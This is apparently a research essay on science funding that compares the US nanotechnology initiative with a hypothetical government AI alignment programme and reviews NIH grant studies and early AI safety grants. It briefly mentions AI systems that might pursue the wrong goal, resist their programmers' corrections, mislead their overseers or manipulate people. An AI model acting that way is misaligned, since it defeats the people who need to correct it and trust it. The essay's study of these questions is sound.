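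Funding established disciplines was one of the NNI's purposes from the start, so chemists and physicists did not capture a programme meant for someone else. Lane and Kalil had argued for the NNI partly to revive the physical sciences, whose federal funding had fallen behind that of biomedicine. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules called buckyballs, told senators in 2000 that physics and chemistry were at the core of nanotechnology. McCray argues that a vote for the NNI was a vote for basic science.

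### How much was relabelling?

The government already classed $270 million of research as nanotechnology in the year before the NNI's first budget, so much existing work came to be called nanotechnology without receiving new money. The National Academies' *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) explains that the White House budget office wrote a definition to tell agencies which programmes to count. The Bioengineering Consortium, a National Institutes of Health group, noted that this definition was meant to cover every agency's work and did not specifically address biomedical research.

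Accountants did this relabelling, and it is harmless in itself. We cannot tell from budget totals or publication figures how often laboratories relabelled their own research to win grants. Lane and Kalil report that articles on nanoscale science rose from 1% of those in widely cited journals in 1992 to over 5% in 2003. But most of those years came before the NNI's first grants, and the count mixes new research with old research under a new name, since chemists have always studied objects of this size. A better measure would compare what the same laboratories worked on before and after 2000.

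### Drexler's complaint and the chemists' reply

In his letter, Drexler complained that interest in fashionable subjects such as biotechnology, materials and microelectronics had "diverted resources into short-term efforts". He thought those efforts were worth making, but he did not want molecular machines neglected and asked for the NNI to treat them as a central priority. He also told the president that policy makers need not defer to "narrow technical experts", because any kind of manufacturing obviously requires machines with moving parts.

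Drexler also accused the programme's leaders of neglecting molecular manufacturing because public fear of its dangers might threaten their funding. They had some reason to worry. In April 2000, while Congress was considering the budget, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that self-copying assemblers might run out of control and destroy the living world. Soon afterwards, a senator spoke of the hysteria over genetically modified food. But McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's article influenced the debate in Congress, and Drexler's claim about the leaders' motives remains unproven.

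The word "diverted" also implies that the money would otherwise have gone to molecular manufacturing, but there is little sign of that. At a conference in November 1998, Drexler joked that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he hadn't applied for any.

The chemists' simpler explanation was that Drexler's machines probably would not work. Smith records that Smalley disagreed with Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and ally of Drexler, over when, or even whether, a controllable self-assembler would be available. Smalley credited Drexler with drawing people into the field, but told MIT Technology Review that Drexler was now "almost a bystander". George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, thought that enthusiasm for assemblers had if anything declined as scientists learned more about making things at this scale. Merkle attributed the split to computer scientists being comfortable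 with the idea because "you can do it on a computer", though a chemist might have objected that this does not show such a machine can be built.

If Smalley and Whitesides were right, the agencies did well to ignore Drexler. But both men worked in fields that stood to gain from the NNI, and their doubts concerned a machine that nobody had seriously tried to build. A panel of such people would have had expertise but also a stake in the result.

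### The review of 2006

In 2003, Congress asked the National Research Council whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules settle into an ordered structure without anyone positioning them, as water molecules do when water freezes. The council's committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and moderately complex devices. It then chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturers could build complex systems with molecular precision.

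Simple self-assembly is not enough for that, because it has no way to correct errors. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a product with 1,000 parts comes out perfect 37% of the time, and one with 10,000 parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Drexler's machines were meant to avoid this by placing each part deliberately. The committee wrote that these machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects.

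Drexler had published technical arguments that such performance was possible. The committee accepted that the arguments used established science, but could not evaluate them confidently because many of the underlying steps had never been demonstrated. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, but not how to make it. The committee compared this kind of work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets for space travel and with studies of space elevators. The comparison is even-handed, since engineers later built the rockets but have not built a space elevator.

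The review concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the best route to them could not be predicted either. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology, responded in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, calling the result "quite good" by the standards of earlier reports from Washington.

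The committee did not find molecular manufacturing impossible, and its advice does not support refusing all proposals for research on it. But the committee also did not support Drexler's request to make the idea a central priority. One per cent of the NNI's 2005 budget, about $10 million a year, would have been enough to attempt some of the first experiments while leaving the rest for other work.

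### Muehlhauser's third explanation

Muehlhauser (2017), by contrast, puts some of the blame on the advocates. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, part of Open Philanthropy's research into the history of philanthropy, examines how several young fields grew or failed to grow. He describes a similar pattern in molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. In both fields, the founders sought popular attention before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists resented the publicity, wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money, and worked to keep the newcomers out.

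The record of the 1998 conference gives some support for this. Drexler praised rudeness as a means of scientific progress, attacked his critics and called it a national disgrace that health policy did not cover cryonics. Merkle was a director of a cryonics organisation. Yet mainstream scientists had not generally shunned Drexler's institute by then. The NSF sponsored a forum at the conference, and a Nobel laureate gave the keynote speech. More than 120 of the 300 or so people attending came from university or government laboratories, although the mainstream scientists came for their own kind of nanotechnology.

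Muehlhauser was very unsure that any of this made a difference, and accepted that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth. His study of these fields was quick. He says George W. Bush created the NNI in 2003, but Bush signed a law extending a programme that Clinton had announced three years earlier. Muehlhauser also chose his cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI, so the similarity between nanotechnology and alignment in his study is not an independent finding.

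### What the programme did to the original idea

Habryka's example combines several claims that need different evidence. The claim that the NNI redefined "nanotechnology" is partly true. Scientists were already using the word broadly before 2000, but the government made the broad meaning official and attached a large budget to it. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015) that "nanotechnology" now often referred to "substantially unrelated" work on materials and small devices. By then he called his own subject atomically precise manufacturing. Losing the name hurt his field, because a student or donor looking for nanotechnology after 2000 would mostly have found other work.

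It is much less clear that the programme reduced work on molecular manufacturing. To show that it did, critics would need to count the people doing such work before and after 2000, or at least give examples of researchers who gave it up for NNI grants. They have done neither. Molecular manufacturing had depended on private support before the NNI, and some work continued afterwards. Zyvex, a company that set out to build Drexler's assembler in the 1990s, contributed a paper on methods of atomically precise manufacturing to the Foresight Institute's *Working Group Proceedings Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007). The paper discusses, for example, how to cap a spot on a surface with a temporary atom so that nothing bonds there too early.

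Conventional researchers also did some of the relevant experiments. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois learned to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and in 2004 Australian scientists used the method to place single phosphorus atoms. The 2006 committee calculated that if chipmakers kept halving the size of their smallest features every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years.

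In terms of the invented example of 50 alignment researchers, the share of newcomers who worked on the intended problem, here molecular manufacturing, may have been close to zero, but nobody has shown that many of the original researchers left or became less productive. On that evidence, the NNI did molecular manufacturing little good and perhaps little harm. It could still have done less visible harm by making the subject look unscientific to young chemists who might have tried it.

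Whether the original idea deserved the money is a separate question, which the 2006 review leaves open. If assemblers are impossible, the government lost nothing by ignoring them, even if it drove people away. "Derailed" is too strong a word, since it implies that molecular manufacturing was making progress towards something worthwhile.

### How far alignment resembles nanotechnology

The closest parallel is how the NNI's supporters won their budget. Officials used an ambitious long-term vision to interest politicians, defined the field broadly enough to include many established researchers, and then funded mostly those researchers. An American programme on "AI safety" in 2016 could easily have done the same, because the term was broad enough to cover both speeches about superhuman machines and grants for image classifiers that cope with snow. Alignment researchers could have lost the use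 of the term, much as Drexler lost "nanotechnology", even if they kept all their staff.

The NNI's example also suggests that alignment researchers would have needed to act before the government committed money. Roco's group settled the definition of nanotechnology and the programme's challenges before Congress approved any funding. By the time Drexler wrote to the president, the programme he wanted to change already had agencies, centres and grantees.

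If Drexler was right, the NNI's leaders avoided his subject because its dangers might frighten the public away from a programme that promised economic growth. The managers of an AI safety programme would have had less reason to hide the dangers of AI, since those dangers would have been the reason for the programme. They might still have found talk of human extinction embarrassing and preferred hazards that were easier to explain to a committee.

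Private money would have given alignment more protection, at least by the end of the decade. A researcher who disliked the terms of a government grant in 2019 could have applied to Open Philanthropy or joined a company's safety team. In 2015 the field had far less private money, so its position was closer to that of Drexler's small institute. The reference programme is also far smaller than the NNI, though still large compared with the field in 2015.

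The analogy is weakest on feasibility. Many chemists thought the particular kind of machine Drexler proposed could not work. Alignment researchers in 2016 were arguing that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal, and they could already show small versions of this problem in existing systems. Reviewers might have misunderstood alignment proposals, but Karnofsky's conversations that year suggest that few would have rejected the whole subject as impossible.

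The two fields are much more similar in how hard it is to judge solutions. Nobody can yet test a method for controlling systems more capable than their overseers, just as nobody can yet test a design for an assembler. The National Research Council's remedy was to fund people who could link theory to experimental demonstrations. Applied to alignment in 2016, this rule would have favoured groups that trained small systems and measured what went wrong, and given little to MIRI's abstract mathematical work. Someone who thought MIRI's work the most important in the field would have seen this as a repeat of what happened in nanotechnology, while someone who doubted that the work applied to real systems would have called it good judgement.

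## What studies of science funding show about steering researchers

Nobody measured whether the American nanotechnology programme changed what individual scientists worked on. Economists have measured this for other public funding, mostly in medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, keeps decades of grant records. These studies test several claims from the dispute of 2022 and 2023, including that grants draw researchers away from their subject, that reviewers choose badly, and that money achieves little when few people can do the work.

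### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Most NIH grants pay for projects that scientists propose themselves. The agency also issues calls for applications on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and sets aside about $2–3 million for each. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) compared 453 of these calls with the earlier work of scientists who could have applied, then looked at which of them applied.

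Most applicants' research was already close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity affected the decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. A bigger budget also attracted applicants, but it had much less influence than similarity.

Myers compared the two influences to estimate how much money it would take for a scientist to change subject. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he finds that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to accept a 30% change in their research. Scientists often make changes of that size, but none of NIH's common grants is worth that much. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early draft that used different units and found that a change of one standard deviation,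 which Myers considered small, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

If it costs $4 million to get an established scientist to change research direction, the reference programme of $10–50 million a year could redirect between 12 and 62 of them in its first five years. That money would also pay for their research. However, the $4 million figure is inferred from which scientists applied for grants, and it depends on Myers's model of how scientists weigh a possible grant against the effort of changing direction. Computer scientists may also be cheaper to redirect than biologists, who may need new equipment and laboratory staff.

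Myers also checked whether the winners did the research that NIH wanted. Better scientists win more often, so he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

This is evidence that calls do more than relabel existing work. If the winners had only renamed work they already planned, their papers should have been no closer to the topic than the losers' papers, unless they also renamed the work in their papers. Targeted calls also look better in the published study than the $4 million figure suggests. Myers found that the calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output might outweigh the cost of the switch.

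The high price of changing subject should also make it hard for a funding call on robustness to draw committed alignment researchers away, but that protection may have been weak in 2015. The scientists Myers studied could ignore a call and apply for an ordinary NIH grant in their own subject. Alignment researchers had few such alternatives, and someone who would otherwise have to leave research may change subject for far less than $4 million.

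Students are cheaper to steer because they have no established research to give up. At $49,000 a year, a four-year fellowship costs about $200,000, a twentieth of Myers's estimate for moving an established biologist partway to a new topic.

### Reviewers who know the subject and reviewers who do not

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how a reviewer's expertise affects scores by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. They received 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormonal system and recruited 142 of the school's researchers to review them. About two thirds of the reviewers had never published on these diseases. Each scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing. The researchers assigned proposals to reviewers at random,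 so differences in proposal quality cannot explain why experts and outsiders gave different scores.

Reviewers who had published on the diseases were harsher, scoring proposals 0.37 points lower on average than those who had not. Boudreau and colleagues also measured how much each proposal's keywords overlapped with those of each reviewer's papers. On this finer scale, reviewers with the least overlap scored proposals 1.1 points higher than those with the most, or 0.9 points higher after an adjustment for some reviewers being more generous in general. When the researchers ranked the proposals using only the scores of each one's closest reviewers, the average proposal moved 32 places out of 150.

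Boudreau and colleagues think experts gave lower scores because they could see more faults, and found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own careers. If machine learning reviewers behave the same way, a panel of robustness researchers in 2016 would have been stricter with robustness proposals than with alignment proposals of similar quality. It would also have been worse at choosing among the alignment proposals, because it would have missed many of their faults. Larks therefore had reason to worry about well-qualified reviewers who did not understand the problem, but those reviewers would probably have chosen poorly among alignment proposals rather than been hostile to them in general.

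Very unusual proposals did score lower. The researchers measured novelty by counting the pairs of keywords in each proposal that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The estimated score fell by about 2.7 points from the least to the most novel proposals. The drop came from the most novel fifth, while among conventional proposals a little more novelty raised the score.

The result on novelty is much less secure than the result on expertise. Nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the author's record, the topic and features such as the number of references. They had the information to do this for only 689 of their 2,130 pairs of reviewer and proposal. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points and can't be distinguished from zero. They argue that the larger penalty holds up under further adjustments, but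 they cannot rule out that the most novel proposals were less promising.

A panel would have found some alignment proposals more novel than others. A proposal to train small systems with reinforcement learning and record which goals they learned would have combined familiar methods in a slightly new way, and that slight novelty might have helped it. MIRI's abstract mathematics would probably have ranked among the most novel fifth of proposals. On these estimates, the leniency of reviewers who work far from the topic would not have offset the penalty for that much novelty.

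Averaging reviewers' scores can also favour safe proposals. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that agencies typically rely on a simple average, although novel ideas seldom get high marks from everyone. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 9, 9 and 3, and another 8, 7 and 7. The second has the higher average, 7.3 to 7.0, even though two of the three reviewers scored the first higher than anyone scored the second. A programme director could fund the first based on the same scores.

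### Renewal and risk

A scientist who wins a grant usually has to apply for more money a few years later. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined whether scientists won a renewal after each of 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They used each grant's published results to measure its riskiness in four ways, and adjusted for the scientist, the institution and the type of grant.

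| Sign of risk | Fall in renewal rate, riskiest tenth compared with safest |
|---|---|
| Results that disrupted existing knowledge | 24.4% |
| Papers that were either great successes or failures | 20.5% |
| A turn away from the scientist's earlier work | 15.2% |
| Work unlike that of others in the field | 9.5% |

Nearly every academic who took up alignment in 2016 would have been leaving an earlier subject. On these figures, a professor who moved into alignment with a first government grant would have been less likely to win a second than a colleague who didn't change subjects. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that the penalty was larger for new investigators, and most people in a young field are new. This could push researchers back to their old subjects at about the time the effect of Myers's calls wore off.

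Among the grants that NIH renewed, the riskier ones produced papers that later patents cited more. This suggests that reviewers were too cautious, even though risky work may have deserved some penalty because it fails more often. The study is observational, so other differences between risky and safe grants could explain part of the gap.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that novel research won renewal more often, which appears to contradict the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues. The difference could be due to the samples. The experiment included proposals that nobody had yet funded, whereas Azoulay and Greenblatt studied only grants that had already passed one review, and novel proposals that pass may be unusually good. In a paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay suggested that NIH use its records of rejected applications to check whether first-time proposals are penalised for risk, and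 run randomised trials of ways to reduce any penalty.

Agencies can use targeted calls for proposals to fund work that cautious review panels might reject. Myers notes that one NIH institute justifies its targeted calls partly as support for high-risk science that does poorly in ordinary review, and partly as a way to build up neglected fields. Alignment research in 2015 was both high-risk and neglected.

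### The terms of a grant

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds scientists rather than projects. It tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its scientists great freedom to experiment. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and tie the money to more concrete proposals. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The Hughes scientists published roughly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published more flops, which is consistent with the freer terms leading them to take more risks.

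Hughes did not appoint people at random, so the researchers had to compare them with scientists who had similar records. If the institute's selectors saw promise that did not show in those records, the comparison overstates the effect of the grant's terms. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH*, an essay on the evidence, calls the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true. It also questions whether the method would work beyond the narrow elite that Hughes supports, and reports that Azoulay is unsure how well it would scale.

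Hughes is private and NIH is public, so the study alone can't show whether the source of the money or its terms made the difference. But a government could offer Hughes's terms, and a private foundation could demand fixed results every year. Wentworth's objection to the incentives that come with public money applies much more strongly to a standard project grant than to public funding on Hughes's terms.

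Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a private programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. This makes Habryka's account of regretful government grantees more believable, although scientists who sought out Fast Grants may have been unusually impatient with agencies.

Hughes's approach would have been hard to copy in alignment. The institute could choose among scientists with long publication records in subjects with established standards. In 2015 few alignment researchers had such a record, and some of the best were not academics. A government funder would have had to rely on one appointed expert's judgement of people, with little to check it against.

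### When there are few people to hire

Most research spending goes on salaries. If the number of qualified people cannot grow quickly, a new programme may raise their pay without producing much more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data on American wages to test this. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in jobs related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a column on his results, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same rises. A general boom in engineering pay is therefore a less likely explanation for the pattern.

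Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30–50% too high. A programme that seemed to buy $100 worth of research would then have bought only $67 to $77 worth. He also argued that public spending crowds out private research, because it raises researchers' wages even for firms that receive no government money.

Alignment in 2017 was an extreme case of scarce talent. About 30 technical researchers at $300,000 each would have cost $9 million a year. If a $9 million programme could have hired only these researchers, it would have doubled their pay and added no research, and MIRI and DeepMind would have had to match the new salaries. The real result would have been better because other machine learning researchers could have learned the subject. But that would have taken time, and in the first years a good part of any money for experienced alignment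 researchers would probably have gone into higher pay.

Congress roughly doubled the NIH budget in five years, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Freeman and Van Reenen report that laboratories hired many more postdocs, who are researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates, but the number of scientists who ran their own laboratories barely changed. Congress then let the budget fall behind inflation, which left the field's larger workforce competing for less money in real terms.

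| Share of applications for the main NIH grants that won funding | 1980 | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants | 22.3% | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Previously funded scientists | 43.8% | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Applicants' odds did not improve during the doubling because applications grew as fast as awards. Three years later, both groups were much worse off than before it began.

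Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the extra money raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. They accepted that output might have been lower without the money, and that a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. They objected mainly to the speed of the increase. Opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one, so a slow rise to the same budget should produce more research.

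Even at its smallest, the reference programme was three times the size of the AI safety field in 2015, so it would have been a far greater shock to that field than the doubling was to medicine. If it had ended after five years, many of its first students would have finished their doctorates just as the jobs disappeared.

Public research spending looks more effective over longer periods. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified every significant change in research budgets at five large federal agencies since the Second World War. In a 2024 revision, they report that increases outside defence led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. This is consistent with Goolsbee's findings, because higher pay can draw people into science over a decade or more even if it buys little research in the first few years. But a long-run gain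 across the economy would not have helped alignment researchers who thought they had only a few years.

### When private money replaces public money

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) linked research grants at 22 American universities to patents, publications and census records of people's careers. They compared what researchers did before and after large, temporary federal funding cuts in their narrow fields. After a cut, researchers published less and started fewer high-tech companies, but patented more. The lost papers tended to be of higher quality. Perlman, another team member, described a shift from federal to private funding in a Faculti interview, *Cutting the innovation engine*.

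This supports the idea that public money is better for open research than the private money that tends to replace it. The finding applies best to alignment research inside AI companies, which can keep useful results to themselves. It applies much less to Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which had no products to protect. The study also covers established researchers who lost public money, and a young field gaining it for the first time would not necessarily change by the same amount in the other direction.

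### A young field with few expert reviewers

Suppose the reference programme had started in 2016 with $10 million a year, a broad call for work on AI safety and a panel of machine learning researchers. Myers's results suggest that most applications would have come from people already working on topics close to the call, which would mainly have meant robustness. The panel would have been fairly generous to the alignment proposals it received, but it would have been bad at picking the best ones and would have given the most unusual ones lower scores. Some grant winners would have done real alignment research for a few years and then returned to their old subjects.

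A programme that concentrated on students would have avoided much of the cost of moving people, but only if it also moved enough established scientists to supervise them. With a five-year budget of $50 million split equally between fellowships and moving established scientists at Myers's price, it would have gained about six supervisors for 127 students, or some 20 students each. If it had spent 80% on established scientists, it would have had ten supervisors for about 50 students, a much more workable five each. Spreading those appointments over several years would also have reduced the kind of disruption that followed the NIH doubling.

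These figures could be too high or too low for machine learning, because nobody has made a comparable estimate for that field. If machine learning researchers change subject more readily than biologists, a funding call for alignment would have brought in more newcomers, but a call in a neighbouring field could also have drawn more existing alignment researchers away. Alignment would have gained from this mobility only if its call had been the more attractive one.

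Medicine is also a favorable setting for panel review. Even the most distant reviewers in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues were accomplished researchers at a medical school, judging work on known diseases. A specialist in image recognition would have had less relevant expertise for judging a proposal about machines more capable than people. Citations by other scientists and by patents give some indication of which medical research was useful, but in alignment they would mostly reflect which approach was popular. A study like that of Azoulay and colleagues therefore could not determine which funder had chosen better.

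None of these studies tested Wentworth's central claim, that a flood of poor work makes good work hard to find. The NIH doubling brought in many new researchers without a visible fall in the number of papers, but that number would keep rising even if the best papers went unread.

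## What early grant calls paid for, 2015–2022

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants were the closest thing to a test of academic review in alignment research. The money was private, mostly from Elon Musk, but a review panel chose among competing proposals, much as an NSF panel would have. If academic review pushes money toward familiar topics, the effect should be visible in these grants.

### The 2015 grants

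The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $6 million, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, listed 37 winners who would share about $7 million for up to three years. About 12% of applicants won grants, which together came to about 7% of the total amount requested by all applicants.

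A research centre on AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge received $1.5 million, and most other grants were small. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported a $49,310 grant for a year's work on forecasting AI progress, which would pay for one part-time researcher and a few extras.

| Main subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and control of advanced systems | 9 | Learning what people want from how they behave |
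| Ethics and intent in more ordinary systems | 4 | Planning software that avoids harmful side effects |
| Robustness, assurance and explanation | 9 | Noticing situations that the designers never foresaw |
| Law, policy, economics and forecasting | 13 | Liability for harm done by autonomous software |
| Training in reasoning | 2 | A summer programme |

Between 24% and 35% of the projects were on target, depending on whether the second row counts. Among the 22 technical projects, the share was 41–59%. Some projects could go in either group. Percy Liang of Stanford, for instance, proposed to study systems that miss the human values behind their training data as well as systems that fail in new conditions. Even 24% is more than twice the 10% assumed for newcomers in the invented example of 50 alignment researchers.

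The panel also funded MIRI, whose abstract mathematics was the work that reviewers seemed most likely to mark down for being very novel. Benja Fallenstein's project there was to build simplified mathematical models, including one of an agent that does not resist its programmers' corrections. In her proposal, she compared this with Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets. The National Research Council had made the same comparison when it assessed Drexler's designs. MIRI's grant led to six of the 42 papers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017).

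An NSF panel might have been less open-minded than the Future of Life Institute's. The institute existed to reduce risks from advanced technology, and its call for work on "robust and beneficial" AI invited proposals about goals as well as reliability. Its panel also included Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals at the end of the first round, and ten advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, though it was not certain, that these ten would otherwise have been dropped. Four of them eventually won grants.

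That success rate is much higher than the 12% for applicants in general, and suggests that the first round had undervalued some good proposals. However, Open Philanthropy had just told the institute that it might contribute money, which could have made the other reviewers more accommodating. If Open Philanthropy's account is right, one well-informed reviewer was responsible for about a tenth of the awards. A government agency could have appointed a similar reviewer if it had known whom to ask.

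### Quality at the margin, and old work under a new name

About eight of the 37 projects would have missed the cut-off without Open Philanthropy's money. From their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. So the proposals just below the cut-off were not worthless. But the reference programme would have gone much further down the list. At $10 million a year for three years, with the same average grant, it would have funded nearly 160 projects, more than half of those proposed.

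Open Philanthropy thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others were good enough that it might have funded them itself. Eight grants went to people and organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done something similar anyway. Open Philanthropy had low confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth.

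It also became more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but continued work the researchers "would have carried out anyway". This relabelling seems to have happened with private money and a sympathetic organiser, so critics of public funding cannot blame it on governments alone. Small grants may have encouraged it. Many projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. A professor could hardly redirect a laboratory with that, and Myers estimated that it takes far more to change an established biologist's research direction.

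### What became of the grantees

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used his grant to study how machines could learn people's preferences. In 2016 he and three colleagues published a method in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot has to learn them from what the person does, so it has a reason to pay attention to the person instead of pursuing a fixed goal. In the same year Open Philanthropy helped him set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its founding members included Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, who had won 2015 grants to study the computational limits of superhuman AI and the risks of automated trading. Neither project was strictly alignment research. Russell was already committed to alignment and may well have recruited both men without the institute's help.

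Paul Christiano's project was about letting a system act as its human operator would have wanted, without asking the operator every time. He then helped develop a way of training systems from people's comparisons of their behaviour, which AI companies later used to make chatbots follow instructions. Jacob Steinhardt used grant support to run a workshop on reliable machine learning. Both men and Amodei, a reviewer in the same round, were among the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out an agenda that mainstream researchers adopted.

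Owain Evans, then at Oxford, studied how to infer what people want when they procrastinate or plan badly. By 2021 he was testing language models for truthfulness. His career suggests that an early grant can keep a good researcher in the field long enough to work on systems that did not exist when it was awarded. These examples are the successes, and many of the 37 projects have no comparable record of later work. Nobody has tracked all the grantees alongside the applicants who narrowly missed out, which would be the proper way to measure the grants' effect.

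### The federal plan of 2016

The American government was already borrowing some of these ideas. Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, had contacted Russell, partly because of an open letter on AI safety that the institute had organised. Russell then pressed for wording similar to the institute's call. On 28 August 2015, less than two months after the institute announced its grants, NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited research on systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell had somewhat more influence over government calls than it had thought.

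This counts against Wentworth's argument that officials cannot find the right experts, since an official found one of the best-known alignment researchers and asked him. But it did not lead to an alignment programme. NSF offered to support the work through its existing Robust Intelligence programme, and a proposal about a robot that notices a faulty camera would have fit the invitation.

In October 2016 NITRD, which coordinates the government's computing research, published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, in which a federal task force set out priorities for all agencies. The task force called designing ethics and value alignment into AI "an open research area", a passage that GCRI, a think tank on catastrophic risks, later quoted with approval (GCRI 2022). The task force also recommended research on systems that rewrite their own software, including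 how to keep them working toward their designers' goals. It was recommending alignment research when the whole field had a few dozen researchers.

NITRD said that the task force paid particular attention to subjects that industry was unlikely to address. Applied strictly, this criterion would have favoured alignment over robustness, because any company that sells a medical scanner or a driverless car has to make it work on unfamiliar inputs. But the plan only set objectives. An agency still had to turn the plan's passage on alignment into a call for proposals and fund it, and none created a programme devoted to alignment before 2023.

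The calls closest to alignment research moved toward topics that were easier to define. At the end of 2016, NSF's *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)* invited proposals for machines that were "cognizant, taskable, reflective, ethical, and knowledge-rich". In 2018, NSF introduced the same programme as one for robust, long-term autonomy in uncertain situations. The opening description no longer mentioned ethics, though applicants could still have proposed work on it. Later that year, NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2018) offered small exploratory grants with the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group, for research on the social challenges of AI.

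### DARPA and the fairness programme

DARPA spent more on related subjects than NSF did. Its Explainable AI programme, announced in 2016, ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to build systems whose decisions a soldier or intelligence analyst could understand and know when to trust. Open Philanthropy thought publicity around the 2015 grants might have contributed to the programme, but had no evidence that it did.

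Research teams built explanation methods and tested them on users. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's leaders reported that people preferred systems that explained themselves. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong, but reading them took effort and could make people worse at their task. These are sensible findings about how people use machines, but they do not show whether an explanation describes what the system really computed. Knowing this would matter most with a system that might mislead its overseers. One critic of the field estimated that over 90% of explainability research had very little value for understanding how AI models work inside.

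Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017, funded research on proving or testing that vehicles and aircraft with learning components stay within safe limits, including after they are in use. Researchers produced tools that calculate the range of outputs a neural network can give for a range of inputs. For example, an engineer could try to prove that a taxiing aircraft will never stray more than a set distance from the centre of the runway. The proof is only possible because someone can write down the distance. Nobody has written an equivalent rule for "does not manipulate people", so alignment lacks the specification that such a proof needs. The institute's 2015 grants for software verification had the same limitation.

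GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, followed in 2019. "Deception" here means people altering an image or corrupting training data to fool a system. Its teams did robustness research and released public software for testing attacks and defences.

NSF and Amazon announced their Fairness in AI programme the same year, and each promised up to $10 million over three years. At that rate, the programme cost about as much per year as the low end of the reference programme. NSF could therefore create a themed AI programme of roughly the right size before 2020, once it had a partner to share the cost and a subject with many active researchers. Most of the work it funded was off target, but neither NSF nor Amazon had called that work alignment research, and it is hard to see it as dilution unless someone counts it as alignment research.

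The DARPA programmes weaken the case that a programme director would have solved the problem of choosing what to fund. Their managers had wide discretion and still chose robustness, assurance and explanation, because the Department of Defense wanted equipment that worked in battle. Discretion would have helped alignment only if the manager wanted to fund it and the agency's mission allowed it.

### Does neighbouring research count?

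The AI researcher Gavin Leech argued in 2020 that academics were contributing far more to safety than alignment researchers assumed. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. Even if only a tiny part of their work was relevant, it might rival the work of the few dozen people working directly on alignment.

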